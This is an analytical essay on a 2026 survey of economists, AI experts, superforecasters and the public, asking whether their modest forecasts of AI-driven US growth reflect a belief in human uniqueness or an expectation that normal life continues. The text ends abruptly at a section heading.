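# Why Forecasters Expect AI to Change the Economy So Little: Belief in Human Uniqueness or an Expectation That Normal Life Continues

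## The puzzle and the two explanations

Economists who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence tend to expect AI to become far more capable while the economy keeps growing at about its present rate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of these expectations. In this survey, led by the Forecasting Research Institute (the "FRI study" from here on), the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.4% in 2025. This forecast is unconditional, meaning that it reflects everything the economist believes, including how likely rapid AI progress is. The economists also gave conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated scenario comes true. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030, but even then the median economist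 expects growth of only 3.5% by 2050.

Some growth theory suggests that AI could have much larger effects. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity growth could exceed 18% a year once AI outperforms the vast majority of workers. They also cite a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson that discusses economic growth of around 30%.

Growth compounds, so these rates are further apart than they look. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 28 years at 2.5%, 20 at 3.5%, a little over four at 18% and less than three at 30%. After 25 years of steady growth, it would be 1.9 times its starting size at 2.5%, 2.4 times at 3.5%, about 63 times at 18% and about 700 times at 30%. Karger and colleagues calculate that even the one extra percentage point economists expect in the rapid scenario would make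 the US economy of 2050 a quarter larger than in the unconditional forecast, roughly the difference between the economy of 2016 and today's.

Most of the high figures are not forecasts. Davidson's 30% is a common threshold for "explosive growth", meaning growth far above any past record. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls it "extremely unlikely" that its model's default figure, 23% growth in 2027, will turn out to be correct. Still, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports predictions of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade that range from 0.1% to 30%. The puzzle is how little economists' forecasts move, not that they fall short of 30%. Economists can assume a world in which machines beat people at most of what people do, and then change their forecast by about one percentage point.

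Perhaps they are right, and no psychology is needed. But people who find the answer strange have offered two kinds of explanation for it.

### The human-uniqueness explanation

One possible explanation is that forecasters assume, without enough evidence, that machines cannot replace some human ability or contribution. This human-uniqueness explanation covers two beliefs that are easily confused. A forecaster may think that machines will never be able to do a certain job, or that a machine could do it perfectly well but people will still want a person to do it.

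In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, describes arguing with "quite capable, smart economists" who began by ruling out explosive growth and turned out to be assuming, without saying so, that AI would fail at many human jobs. A typical objection is that even if research became cheap and abundant, firms would still need marketing, management and entrepreneurs. Shulman replies that people learn to do those jobs, so an AI that can learn whatever people can learn will do them too. He says some of the economists then revised their views considerably, while others often answer that such an AI is too unlike current technology to be worth discussing. His account makes clear what the mistake would be, but it is one side's memory of private arguments, so it isn't evidence of how common the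 mistake is.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who works on AI, makes the same point as a matter of logic in *Taking AGI Literally* (2026). Economists often argue that growth will stall at a bottleneck task, one that still needs people and so limits output however cheap everything else becomes. Cunningham replies that if such a task exists, AI cannot yet do everything people do, so the forecaster is no longer answering the question. This objection works against anyone who was asked about AI that does *every* task. It is weaker against the economists in the FRI study, whose scenario described AI that does *most* tasks, because they could accept the whole scenario and still find a bottleneck in the remaining tasks.

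A preference for human service is harder to assume away, because people could keep it however capable machines become. Cunningham treats it as a separate objection, with teachers and therapists as his examples, and doubts that it explains low growth. He argues that it could keep people in work and shift income towards them while the output of every other good kept doubling. However, growth statistics weight each good by what people spend on it, so if human services came to absorb most spending, their slow growth would drag down the total. He also thinks people have historically moved away from human service, since they once went to a local tailor, musician or furniture-maker and now buy from catalogues and listen to recordings.

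Shulman recalls someone, perhaps Tim Berners-Lee, saying that nobody would ever want a robot nanny. He answers that a mature robot nanny would be available day and night, teach better than the best human teacher and cost almost nothing. If incomes were roughly equal, a parent who insisted on a human nanny would have to work about an hour for every hour of care. He thinks people dismiss robot nannies because they find it very hard to consider a world significantly different from ours, and they imagine today's AI in that world. If he's right, a remark that sounds like belief in human uniqueness reflects a failure to imagine change.

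### The normal-life prior

A prior is what a forecaster expects before looking at the details of a case. The normal-life prior is a strong expectation that the economy and daily life will stay close to their recent course, whatever new technology arrives. Someone who holds it needn't believe that people are special. They may agree that AI could do every job, including their own, and still expect 2050 to look like a somewhat richer 2026.

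Karger and colleagues write that their own forecasters may have "over-anchored to historical data", since the survey displayed past figures prominently next to the questions. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has seen. Shulman and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, point instead to economists' habits. Economists concentrate on growth over the last few decades and pay less attention to how it has changed over hundreds or thousands of years, which in Wiblin's words "teaches almost the opposite lesson". Economists have also spent generations correctly telling the public that machines do not cause mass unemployment, and Shulman suspects this has left them with an "allergic reaction" to the idea of AI that automates everything.

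Some people online say more bluntly that economists have a status quo bias. One of them meant that economists' predictions about employment contradicted their own predictions of how much work AI would do, and also thought that AI researchers who foresee a social revolution have an "excitement bias". Cunningham describes having the normal-life prior himself. In arguments about politics or technology, he usually irritates people by saying "this too will pass" and finding a historical parallel. After two years of work on the economics of AI, he felt he had never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can.

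This prior is not necessarily a bias, because good forecasters also start from past frequencies. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one at hand, and take their first estimate from it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a number of economists doubt that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* similarly argues that keeping a leading economy growing at even 3% a year is already a "herculean task", and that this should count against predictions of ten times as much. The economist Matt Clancy, who takes the cautious side in Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, also gives reasons why the old pattern should persist. Cunningham sums them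 up as the slow automation of tasks and bottlenecks from experiments and regulation.

The bias differs from the sensible habit in how the forecaster responds to a relevant change. Past growth rates come from economies in which people did most of the work and nearly all of the research, and the number of people grew slowly. The rapid scenario removes much of that constraint. A forecaster with a reasonable prior should ask how much weight past growth rates still deserve, and may decide they deserve a good deal because energy, regulation and slow adoption would remain constraints. A biased forecaster can reach the same number without considering this question, so we can't identify the bias from the forecast alone.

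### What would tell them apart

Shulman offers both explanations in one interview and does not treat them as rivals. Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics, also combines them. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he wrote that his fellow economists typically hold, "by an unspoken assumption", that AI will always be "normal technology, a tool in people's hands". The words "normal technology" express the expectation that normal life continues, and "a tool in people's hands" expresses the belief in human uniqueness, since a tool needs a person to use it. The two are still worth separating as hypotheses, because they lead us to expect different things from the same forecaster.

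| What to look at | If forecasters think machines will never be able to do some jobs | If forecasters think people will still want a person | If forecasters hold a normal-life prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth forecast once AI's ability is assumed | Rises sharply | Rises, though many jobs remain | Barely moves |
| Forecasts of change from causes other than AI | May be large | May be large | Small as well |
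| Jobs expected to survive | Those that seem to need creativity, judgement or dexterity | Those in which customer and worker meet, such as care and teaching | Today's mix, continuing on its present trend |
| Reasons given | Things AI cannot do | Trust, taste and human contact | Past growth rates, earlier technologies, lack of precedent |

The growth forecast comes first partly because it also tests a simpler view. A reply to *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* holds that economists leave radical AI out of their thinking because they don't expect it to have such capabilities, not because they are confused. If so, granting the capabilities should change their forecasts a great deal. A forecast that hardly changes counts against that view, and also seems to count against the belief that machines will never be able to do certain jobs. But respondents may not really grant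 the assumption. Shulman thinks that people asked about AI that can do everything commonly substitute something closer to existing systems, and the forecasts of someone who does this will look the same as those of someone with a normal-life prior. The FRI study also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, not how widely firms use it, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use. A small rise in the forecast may therefore reflect an expected diffusion lag, the delay between a technology becoming capable and its wide use.

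Forecasts about other causes of change would make a cleaner test. A belief in human uniqueness wouldn't affect how much people expect a new energy source or a collapse in birth rates to change growth. If the same people expect little change from those too, they have a general prior against large changes rather than one specific to AI. The FRI study can't settle this because it varied only AI progress and a few government policies.

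Forecasts that some jobs will survive are limited evidence of a belief in human uniqueness. Growth in care work, for example, fits a belief that people will always want human carers, but an ageing population would produce it without any AI. A better test is whether forecasters rank jobs differently when they assume much more capable AI. If they accept that robots can do the physical side of care and still rank care workers near the top, a preference for human contact explains this better than doubt about what machines can do.

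The reasons forecasters write down are the most direct evidence, but also the easiest to misread. Someone who expects ordinary growth and has to justify the number will look for an argument, and "a machine could never do that" is an easy one to find. That person would sincerely believe in human uniqueness, but the belief would have had little effect on the forecast. The belief can also lead to the expectation, if decades of seeing machines fall short of people taught the forecaster to expect continuity. Both explanations can be true of one person, and a survey median may combine economists who hold one belief with economists who hold the other.

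Even if one of these explanations is correct, the forecasts could still be right, because what causes a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. An economist who writes 2.5% out of habit will be right if the economy grows by 2.5%. An AI researcher biased by excitement could also be right. Whether the low forecasts are sound depends on the economics and on how far anyone's long-range forecasts deserve trust. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu find most of the arguments they review unlikely to be decisive. They judge explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but think high confidence in it is unwarranted. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* (2018), neither group has "a great track record" in long-range forecasting.

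## What forecasters predict when told that AI has surpassed people

The FRI study ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in past tournaments were very accurate. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

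Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review like a good PhD student and handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent can outperform AI. It finishes years of research in months or days, writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer, and matches a highly competent chief executive at running a publishing company. Robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

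A capability counted only if an AI system could do the task about as reliably as the people who do it for a living, and cost no more than a suitable professional would earn in the same time. Firms did not need to have adopted it.

Respondents then estimated the chance that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for the world. Economists on average gave 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate and 14.0% to the rapid. The other groups also thought the rapid scenario least likely, with AI experts giving it 16.1%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

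### The forecasts

The table shows each group's median forecast of average annual US economic growth over five years, with the group's median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts in brackets. A person's 90th percentile forecast is the rate they think growth has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
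|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| General public | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 3.0% (1.0–5.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The forecasts for the late 2020s are a weak test of what people think very capable AI would do, because they cover growth only up to the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. The forecasts for the late 2040s matter more here, because AI with the abilities described would have existed for 14 to 19 years by then.

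Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, is a common measure of technological progress. It grew by about 1.0% a year in the five years to 2025. The median economist expects 1.5% in the late 2040s unconditionally and 2.5% in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues note that the information technology boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points to TFP growth. The increase from 1.0% to 2.5% would be a little more than twice as large.

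Economists do expect work to change. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. The 4.2-point gap between the two scenarios equals about 11 million of America's roughly 270 million adults, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. The smaller workforce also explains part of the modest growth forecast. In the rapid scenario, economists expect output per hour in the late 2040s to grow 1.5 points faster than in their unconditional forecast, but GDP to grow only 1.0 point faster.

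Other answers describe a world much like today's. In the rapid scenario, economists expect unemployment of 6% in 2050, compared with 5% when no scenario is assumed. They expect Americans to rate their lives at 6.5 out of 10, compared with 6.7 in 2024.

The larger changes all have precedents. Karger and colleagues point out that US growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973 and that labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s. Economists expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of the country's wealth in the rapid scenario, a share last reached in the late 1930s. An expectation that recent trends will continue wouldn't produce these forecasts, but a looser expectation of normal life, in which anything that has happened before can happen again, would. However, forecasters also give some chance to larger changes than their central forecasts. In the rapid scenario, the median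 economist sees a one-in-ten chance that participation in 2050 would be below 45.5%.

### Why the unconditional forecast is not the puzzle

The survey seems to contain a contradiction. The average economist puts the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%, yet the median growth forecast is barely above the recent rate. The contradiction disappears if we weight economists' median forecast in each scenario for the late 2020s by the average probability they gave that scenario:

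(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = 0.77 + 1.23 + 0.46 ≈ 2.5

This matches their unconditional forecast of 2.5%. For the late 2040s, with medians of 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5%, the same calculation gives 2.6%, and economists' unconditional forecast was again 2.5%. Group medians don't have to combine this way, as averages do, but the match suggests that economists did include AI in their unconditional forecasts. This leaves open why they expect so little growth in the rapid scenario.

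If the economists had expected 18% growth in that scenario, the rate in Korinek's model, the weighted average would be 4.5%. But the survey asked for medians, and the size of an unlikely boom barely affects a median. A 14% chance of growth far above the normal range moves the median only from the 50th to the 58th percentile of ordinary outcomes. Given the uncertainty the economists expressed, that shift is about a quarter of a percentage point, whether the boom brings growth of 18% or 50%.

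The 90th percentile is much more sensitive to the chance of a boom. If a boom has a 14% chance, the top tenth of all outcomes are all booms, so the 90th percentile has to be a boom growth rate. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expected about 18% growth in it should have put their unconditional 90th percentile near 18%. The median economist put it at 4.0% for the late 2020s and 5.0% for the late 2040s.

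This test is weaker for people who think rapid progress less likely. The median economist gave it a 10% chance, and a quarter gave it 6.7% or less. If someone gives a boom less than a 10% chance, their 90th percentile may not reflect it. The conditional forecasts avoid this problem because respondents had to assume the rapid scenario. Even under that assumption, the median economist's 90th percentile for the late 2040s is 7.0%, well short of 18%.

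The low probability of the rapid scenario also does little to justify low unconditional forecasts for the 2040s, because it is only the probability that AI reaches that level by the end of 2030. Someone who expects AI to surpass people in 2038 should choose the slow or moderate scenario for 2030 and still include the more capable AI in a forecast for 2045. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. A forecaster who agreed, and who expected such AI to cause a boom, would have good reason to give a much higher forecast for the late 2040s than for the late 2020s, but the median economist gave 2.5% for both.

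### Who answered

The sample is small and selective. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, or about 3%, finished the survey. They also sent about 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies, counting some people twice, and 30 finished. People who think GDP will be meaningless by 2050 may have been less willing to spend eight hours forecasting it, but we can't tell from the survey whether that happened. Superforecasters responded far more often (38 of 54), though the team recruited them through its existing contacts.

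Karger and colleagues invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics and many other prominent economists, but only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from their list of well-known names. The sample was also younger and more European than the group they invited. To correct for this, they gave more weight to underrepresented groups, such as experienced and North American economists. Without the weights, economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario would be 4.0% instead of 3.5%, and their participation forecast for 2050 would be 58% instead of 55%.

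The team also asked experts and superforecasters to review answers that seemed inconsistent or extreme, including any growth forecast above 30%, and excluded some that remained inconsistent. This lowered several medians slightly. The superforecasters' median for the rapid scenario in the late 2040s fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, while the economists' stayed at 3.5%.

None of these adjustments brings the forecasts close to explosive growth. Resampling the economists' answers gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 4.0% for their median forecast for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. For AI experts, the interval is 3.5% to 7.0%. Non-response is harder to dismiss, particularly at AI companies, where almost no one who was approached responded.

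### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham (2025) called for more forecasts of AI's economic effects in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, notes he wrote after an AI conference. Karger and colleagues quote his view of why existing forecasts differ so much: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, people who agreed about what AI will be able to do would mostly agree about growth.

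Published estimates partly support his view. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists fourteen, and those at the two extremes rest on very different assumptions about AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI affects only 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and finds that it adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Korinek and Suh assume that AI automates everything within twenty years, and get 18% growth. A single model can produce a similar range. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, find that AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 under modest change, but raises growth to 15% a year if it does almost half of today's cognitive work by then.

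Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about their own respondents. They use a variance decomposition, which measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average and divides that spread among its sources. It has three steps:

1. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile growth forecasts, once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario. From these curves and the probability the economist gave to rapid progress, they worked out what the same person must expect if progress is slow or moderate.
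2. They pooled the curves. In effect, they drew a scenario at random, then an economist, and then a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario.
3. They divided the variance of the pooled outcomes into four parts.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
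| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects therefore accounts for about fifty times as much of the variance as disagreement about its capabilities. For the late 2040s, the figures are 19.4% and 0.3%. A social media thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributed 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about capabilities. That figure combines the last two rows, and most of it is each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen rather than disagreement between people.

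This doesn't refute Cunningham as thoroughly as it seems to, because the size of the last row depends on the low forecasts themselves. In the formula, disagreement about capabilities contributes

d² × v

where d is the gap in expected growth between the rapid scenario and the others, and v is the variance in the probabilities that different economists gave to the rapid scenario. These probabilities vary a good deal: a quarter of economists gave 6.7% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more. But the published shares imply that d is only about one percentage point, so the variation has little to act on. If economists expected the rapid scenario to add about seven points to growth, the same variation in probabilities would contribute as much variance as their disagreement about effects does now. At fifteen points it would contribute about four times as much.

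The study shows the same thing with two invented forecasters, who expect growth of 8% and 6% in the rapid scenario and give it probabilities of 40% and 10%. Their disagreement about capabilities accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about effects accounts for 3%. Cunningham's claim could therefore hold for people who expect AI to transform growth, such as some in the AI industry, but not for the economists who answered this survey.

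The decomposition also can't explain why the forecasts are low overall, because it only measures differences between forecasters. If every economist assumed that people are irreplaceable, or expected equally strongly that normal life would continue, that belief would lower all their forecasts without adding to the disagreement.

Two choices in handling the data probably reduced the measured effect of capabilities further. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, but some experts had forecast growth well above that. They also dropped people whose answers were inconsistent. For example, someone who thinks rapid progress is likely and expects it to raise growth enormously must also have a wide unconditional range. If they gave a narrow one, the calculation leaves a negative variance for the slow and moderate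 scenarios, which is impossible. The team reports dropping 11% to 21% of economists' distributions, depending on the question, although a table in the appendix gives 6% to 16%. They dropped around 40% of the public's growth forecasts. These exclusions are more likely to remove people who think AI's capabilities matter a great deal, because a large gap between scenarios makes this inconsistency more likely.

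A more direct test shows that people who expect rapid AI progress don't expect much faster growth. Karger and colleagues divided the economists into those who gave the rapid scenario more than the median probability and the rest. For the late 2040s, the first group forecast growth of 3.0% unconditionally and the second 2.5%. Assuming the rapid scenario, they forecast 4.0% and 3.3%. Among superforecasters, both groups forecast 2.5% unconditionally.

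A second survey had similar results. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, included a shorter version of the FRI survey in February and early March 2026. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as in the FRI study. But LEAP's economists forecast growth in the late 2040s of 3.0% unconditionally and 4.0% in the rapid scenario, each only half a point above the FRI figure. The two surveys questioned different people, so comparing them doesn't show how one person's forecast would change if they became more confident about AI. Still, if doubts about AI progress were holding the forecasts down, it would be surprising for economists who thought the rapid scenario twice as likely to forecast nearly the same growth.

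Although all the forecasters had read the same description of AI, a minority expected much larger changes. Of the 66 economists whose answers Karger and colleagues used for this comparison, 16 expected growth of at least 5% in the late 2020s in the rapid scenario. They expected only 46.6% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050 in that scenario, compared with 58% for the other economists. The gap was wider among superforecasters, with the ten who expected fast growth predicting 30% participation and the rest predicting 59%. Perhaps the minority doesn't share the majority's expectation that normal life will continue, but the split also fits the human-uniqueness explanation, because someone who thinks machines can replace people should expect both faster growth and fewer workers.

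### Whether respondents accepted the premise

Economists' growth forecasts were one point higher under the rapid scenario. This small rise is evidence that their low forecasts don't come from a belief that machines will never be able to do certain jobs, but only if respondents accepted the scenario's premise and the premise covered all the jobs that matter.

Some respondents altered the scenarios they were given. Karger and colleagues found from respondents' written reasons that these people most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Anyone who did this under the rapid scenario was forecasting a world in which machines still can't do much of the physical work. The team thinks such departures had a limited effect on its results because respondents mostly departed in the same direction. That is a good reason to think the departures don't explain much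 of the disagreement, but they could still help explain the low forecasts, since they would lower many people's forecasts together.

Respondents could also accept the scenario in full and still expect the work left to people to be a bottleneck. In the scenario, human creativity and leadership still have a role, mainly in setting the overall direction, and an economist may think this work is hard to replace and essential to everything else.

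The survey's rule about cost gives economists a reason for caution unrelated to human uniqueness. An AI system meets the survey's standard even if it costs as much as the person it replaces. Replacing one worker with one such system saves nothing, although firms could still gain by adding systems faster than population growth adds workers. Growth depends on how cheap the systems become and how many the available chips and electricity can support, and the scenario specifies neither. A forecaster who assumes that AI costs about as much as human labor should therefore predict less growth than one who assumes it costs a hundredth as much.

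Slow adoption could also matter, even in the 2040s. Under the rapid scenario, economists expect people to use generative AI in 24% of US work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, while superforecasters expect only 33% in 2050. These 2050 figures are low for a technology that would by then have been better than people at most tasks for nearly twenty years. But they may understate AI's role, because they exclude work that AI does entirely on its own.

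The premise is loose enough for the AI experts to give very different forecasts. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them expect growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, and another quarter expect 3.1% or less. They may disagree about which jobs AI leaves to people, what it costs, or how quickly an economy can change. To rule out a belief in human uniqueness as a cause of low forecasts, a survey would have to describe AI that can do every job for much less than a person's wage, then check that respondents were still assuming such AI when they made their forecasts.

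## The reasons forecasters give

People who took the FRI study's survey also had to explain their forecasts in writing. The team offered prizes for the best explanations, with ten of $500 for experts, two of $500 for superforecasters and twenty of $100 for the public.

Karger and colleagues analysed the explanations forecasters gave for their forecasts of four outcomes: GDP growth, TFP growth, labour force participation and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households. A language model extracted the main reasons, and the researchers read the explanations to correct its list. A second model then tagged each appearance of those reasons. The published summaries for growth and participation list the most frequent reasons without counts, so a leading reason could have come from nearly all respondents or from a third of them.

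### Slow adoption, headwinds and past growth

Economists often wrote that AI would raise productivity. The reason they gave most often for expecting it to add so little to growth was slow and uneven adoption. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures, and economists expected something similar from AI. They also cited trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. They thought shortages of energy, chips and data centres would limit how fast firms could use AI. For the rapid scenario, some added mass withdrawal from work, social unrest or human extinction.

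Past growth rates were also a common theme, but they were the leading reason only among superforecasters. They were superforecasters' leading reason for their TFP forecasts too. This could reflect an expectation that normal life will continue, or just their usual forecasting method.

Some reasons for low forecasts of total factor productivity (TFP) are compatible with AI mattering a lot. Economists pointed out that AI needs enormous investment in data centres and power. If workers produce more because firms have bought more equipment, statisticians attribute the gain to capital rather than to TFP. A forecaster could therefore expect a large rise in output per worker and still give a low figure for TFP.

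The main themes in forecasters' explanations of their GDP forecasts don't include the belief that some work can only be done by people. However, forecasters who cite slow adoption may hold that belief without stating it. Electrification took decades partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new ways of working. An economist who expects AI to follow the same timetable may be assuming that people will still have to do the reorganising, even though in the rapid scenario AI can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Or the economist may have considered this and concluded that regulators, customers and existing firms would slow adoption anyway. Few of the written explanations are detailed enough to show which.

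### Human roles and past trends in the published examples

Karger and colleagues printed 36 explanations in full, nine for each outcome. They grouped the explanations by whether the writer's unconditional forecast for 2030 was high, middling or low, and had a language model score them for argument, clarity, comprehension and evidence. They printed the three highest-scoring explanations from each group, leaving out any that a detector judged to be mostly AI-written. This selection favours articulate people and unusual forecasts. For GDP, people with high forecasts wrote a third of the printed examples but only 17 of the 99 explanations. Some people also appear more than once. The 36 examples are therefore a poor sample of the survey, but they let us follow whole arguments rather than tags.

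Four of the 36 appeal to something only people can do or provide, and all four are about labour force participation. One economist expected most of the few remaining jobs to be where "society chooses to keep humans in the loop", such as politics, medicine and parts of teaching. A superforecaster expected work for politicians, judges and artists whose audience "prefers a human voice". Another thought some professions would keep people "for aesthetic reasons if nothing else". Only the fourth, also a superforecaster, argued mainly from ability, imagining that AI might need a few managers and manual workers "to do the things it can't do".

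By contrast, forecasters refer to current or past growth, or to an earlier technology, in 13 of the 18 explanations for GDP and TFP. They do not argue in any of the 18 that growth will be low because some work will always need people. One superforecaster expected growth in 2030 to be below "the historical average of around 2% to 3%". Another called a TFP forecast "a modest bump" above the historical rate. An economist noted that "it took 50 years for the median manufacturing company to switch to electricity".

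Forecasters who cite the past don't always predict low growth. The economist who cited electricity expected AI to spread faster than electricity did and gave high growth rates for 2050 in every scenario. One superforecaster started from recent TFP growth of about 1% a year, then wrote that with rapid AI progress, five to ten years' worth of growth should happen in one.

Believing that people will keep some roles doesn't always lead to a forecast close to the present either. Two superforecasters who held this belief estimated how much work people would keep. One allowed 10% for jobs where people would still want a person, and perhaps another 15% for jobs that don't exist yet. The other put the floor for participation at about 25%. Both estimates are far below the median forecasts of around 55% for 2050 in the rapid scenario. If the typical respondent's forecast is based on human uniqueness,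 that respondent must think people are irreplaceable in many more jobs than these two do.

Some forecasters seem to assume a human contribution without defending it. One economist forecast TFP growth of only 2% in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario, partly because inequality might leave talented people "locked out of the innovation economy". That would matter much less if AI were doing most of the research, as the scenario suggests. Many respondents also expected new occupations to replace lost ones, particularly if AI progress was slow or moderate. They may be drawing on history, since this happened after earlier waves of automation. But it will happen again only if people still do something better or more cheaply than machines, or if customers want some things from a person. The expectation of new jobs could therefore fit either of our two explanations, and counting reasons can't show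 which one lies behind it.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The questions themselves may have produced much of the 13-to-none ratio in favor of the normal-life prior. Past growth figures were displayed next to the question, so a past rate was easy to cite, and citing one looks respectable to judges awarding prizes. A feeling that people are special is harder to defend, and even harder to turn into a percentage. When the question was about work, four of nine explanations appealed to human roles.

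People may also unknowingly give a reason other than the one that moved them. Someone who feels that no machine could replace a good manager might write about adoption delays instead. Karger and colleagues found that people with lower unconditional forecasts were more likely to mention economic and political headwinds. This could be because expecting headwinds lowered their forecasts, or because they settled on low forecasts first and then looked for reasons.

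A stated reason is better evidence of what shaped a forecast when the forecaster shows how it led to the number. One economist started with the historical ratio of TFP growth to labour productivity growth, 0.45, then lowered it to 0.4 for 2030 and raised it to 0.5 for 2050, explaining each change. Past data clearly shaped that forecast. The superforecaster who added 10% and 15% likewise shows how a belief about human roles affected the forecast. Most other explanations list considerations and then give a figure, or give no figure.

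None of the 18 growth explanations gives the bottleneck argument. Economists know the argument and it is respectable, so anyone whose forecast depended on it could have written it down without embarrassment. Its absence is still modest evidence against a conscious belief in human uniqueness as the main cause of low growth forecasts, though it is little evidence against an unconscious one.

### Extreme futures and ordinary numbers

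Some respondents described a transformed world but had trouble choosing a number for it. One economist wrote that by 2050 "my tails become 'weird'", gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and entered growth of −100% for it. For the best case, "material utopia for all", the economist entered 20% growth but conceded that such numbers were by then "somewhat meaningless".

One superforecaster went further, expecting "super AGI" by 2035 and, by 2050, abundant fusion power and cheap automation of practically any task, with growth limited only by "the laws of physics". But this person based the growth forecasts for 2050 on American history, using the average rate from 1949 to 1969, 5.3%, for the slow scenario, one and a half times that, 8%, for the moderate one, and roughly double, 10.4%, for the rapid one. These forecasts are high by the survey's standards, and the superforecaster admitted that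 estimating growth in such conditions was extremely difficult. Nothing in the future this person described explains why growth should be one and a half or two times the post-war rate. A belief that people are irreplaceable can't explain those multiples either, because this forecaster expected machines to do nearly everything.

Forecasters who fear catastrophe may also give a lower median for growth without expecting normal life to continue. Another superforecaster gave a better than even chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most work, would arrive by 2050, and a 40% chance that humanity would die out if it did. Together these imply at least a 20% chance of extinction. If extinction makes up the lowest fifth of growth outcomes, the overall median is about the 38th percentile of the outcomes in which people survive. This forecaster still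 expected AGI to boost growth massively, but the risk of extinction could lower the median a lot for someone unsure whether to expect a boom or a disaster.

Timing is a more common reason for modest figures. In four of the nine GDP explanations, forecasters argue that AI's boost to growth may have faded by the late 2040s. One economist, whose 3.5% forecast for the rapid scenario matched the economists' median, thought growth would be fastest while firms were adopting AI and would slow once they had "effectively saturated" their industries with it. If adoption peaked between 2040 and 2045, growth in the following five years could be much lower. The FRI survey covered growth in the late 2020s and the late 2040s but not in between, so someone could forecast 3.5% for both periods and still expect a boom in the 2030s. The explanations don't show how many forecasters thought this.

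### A superforecaster who expected 32%

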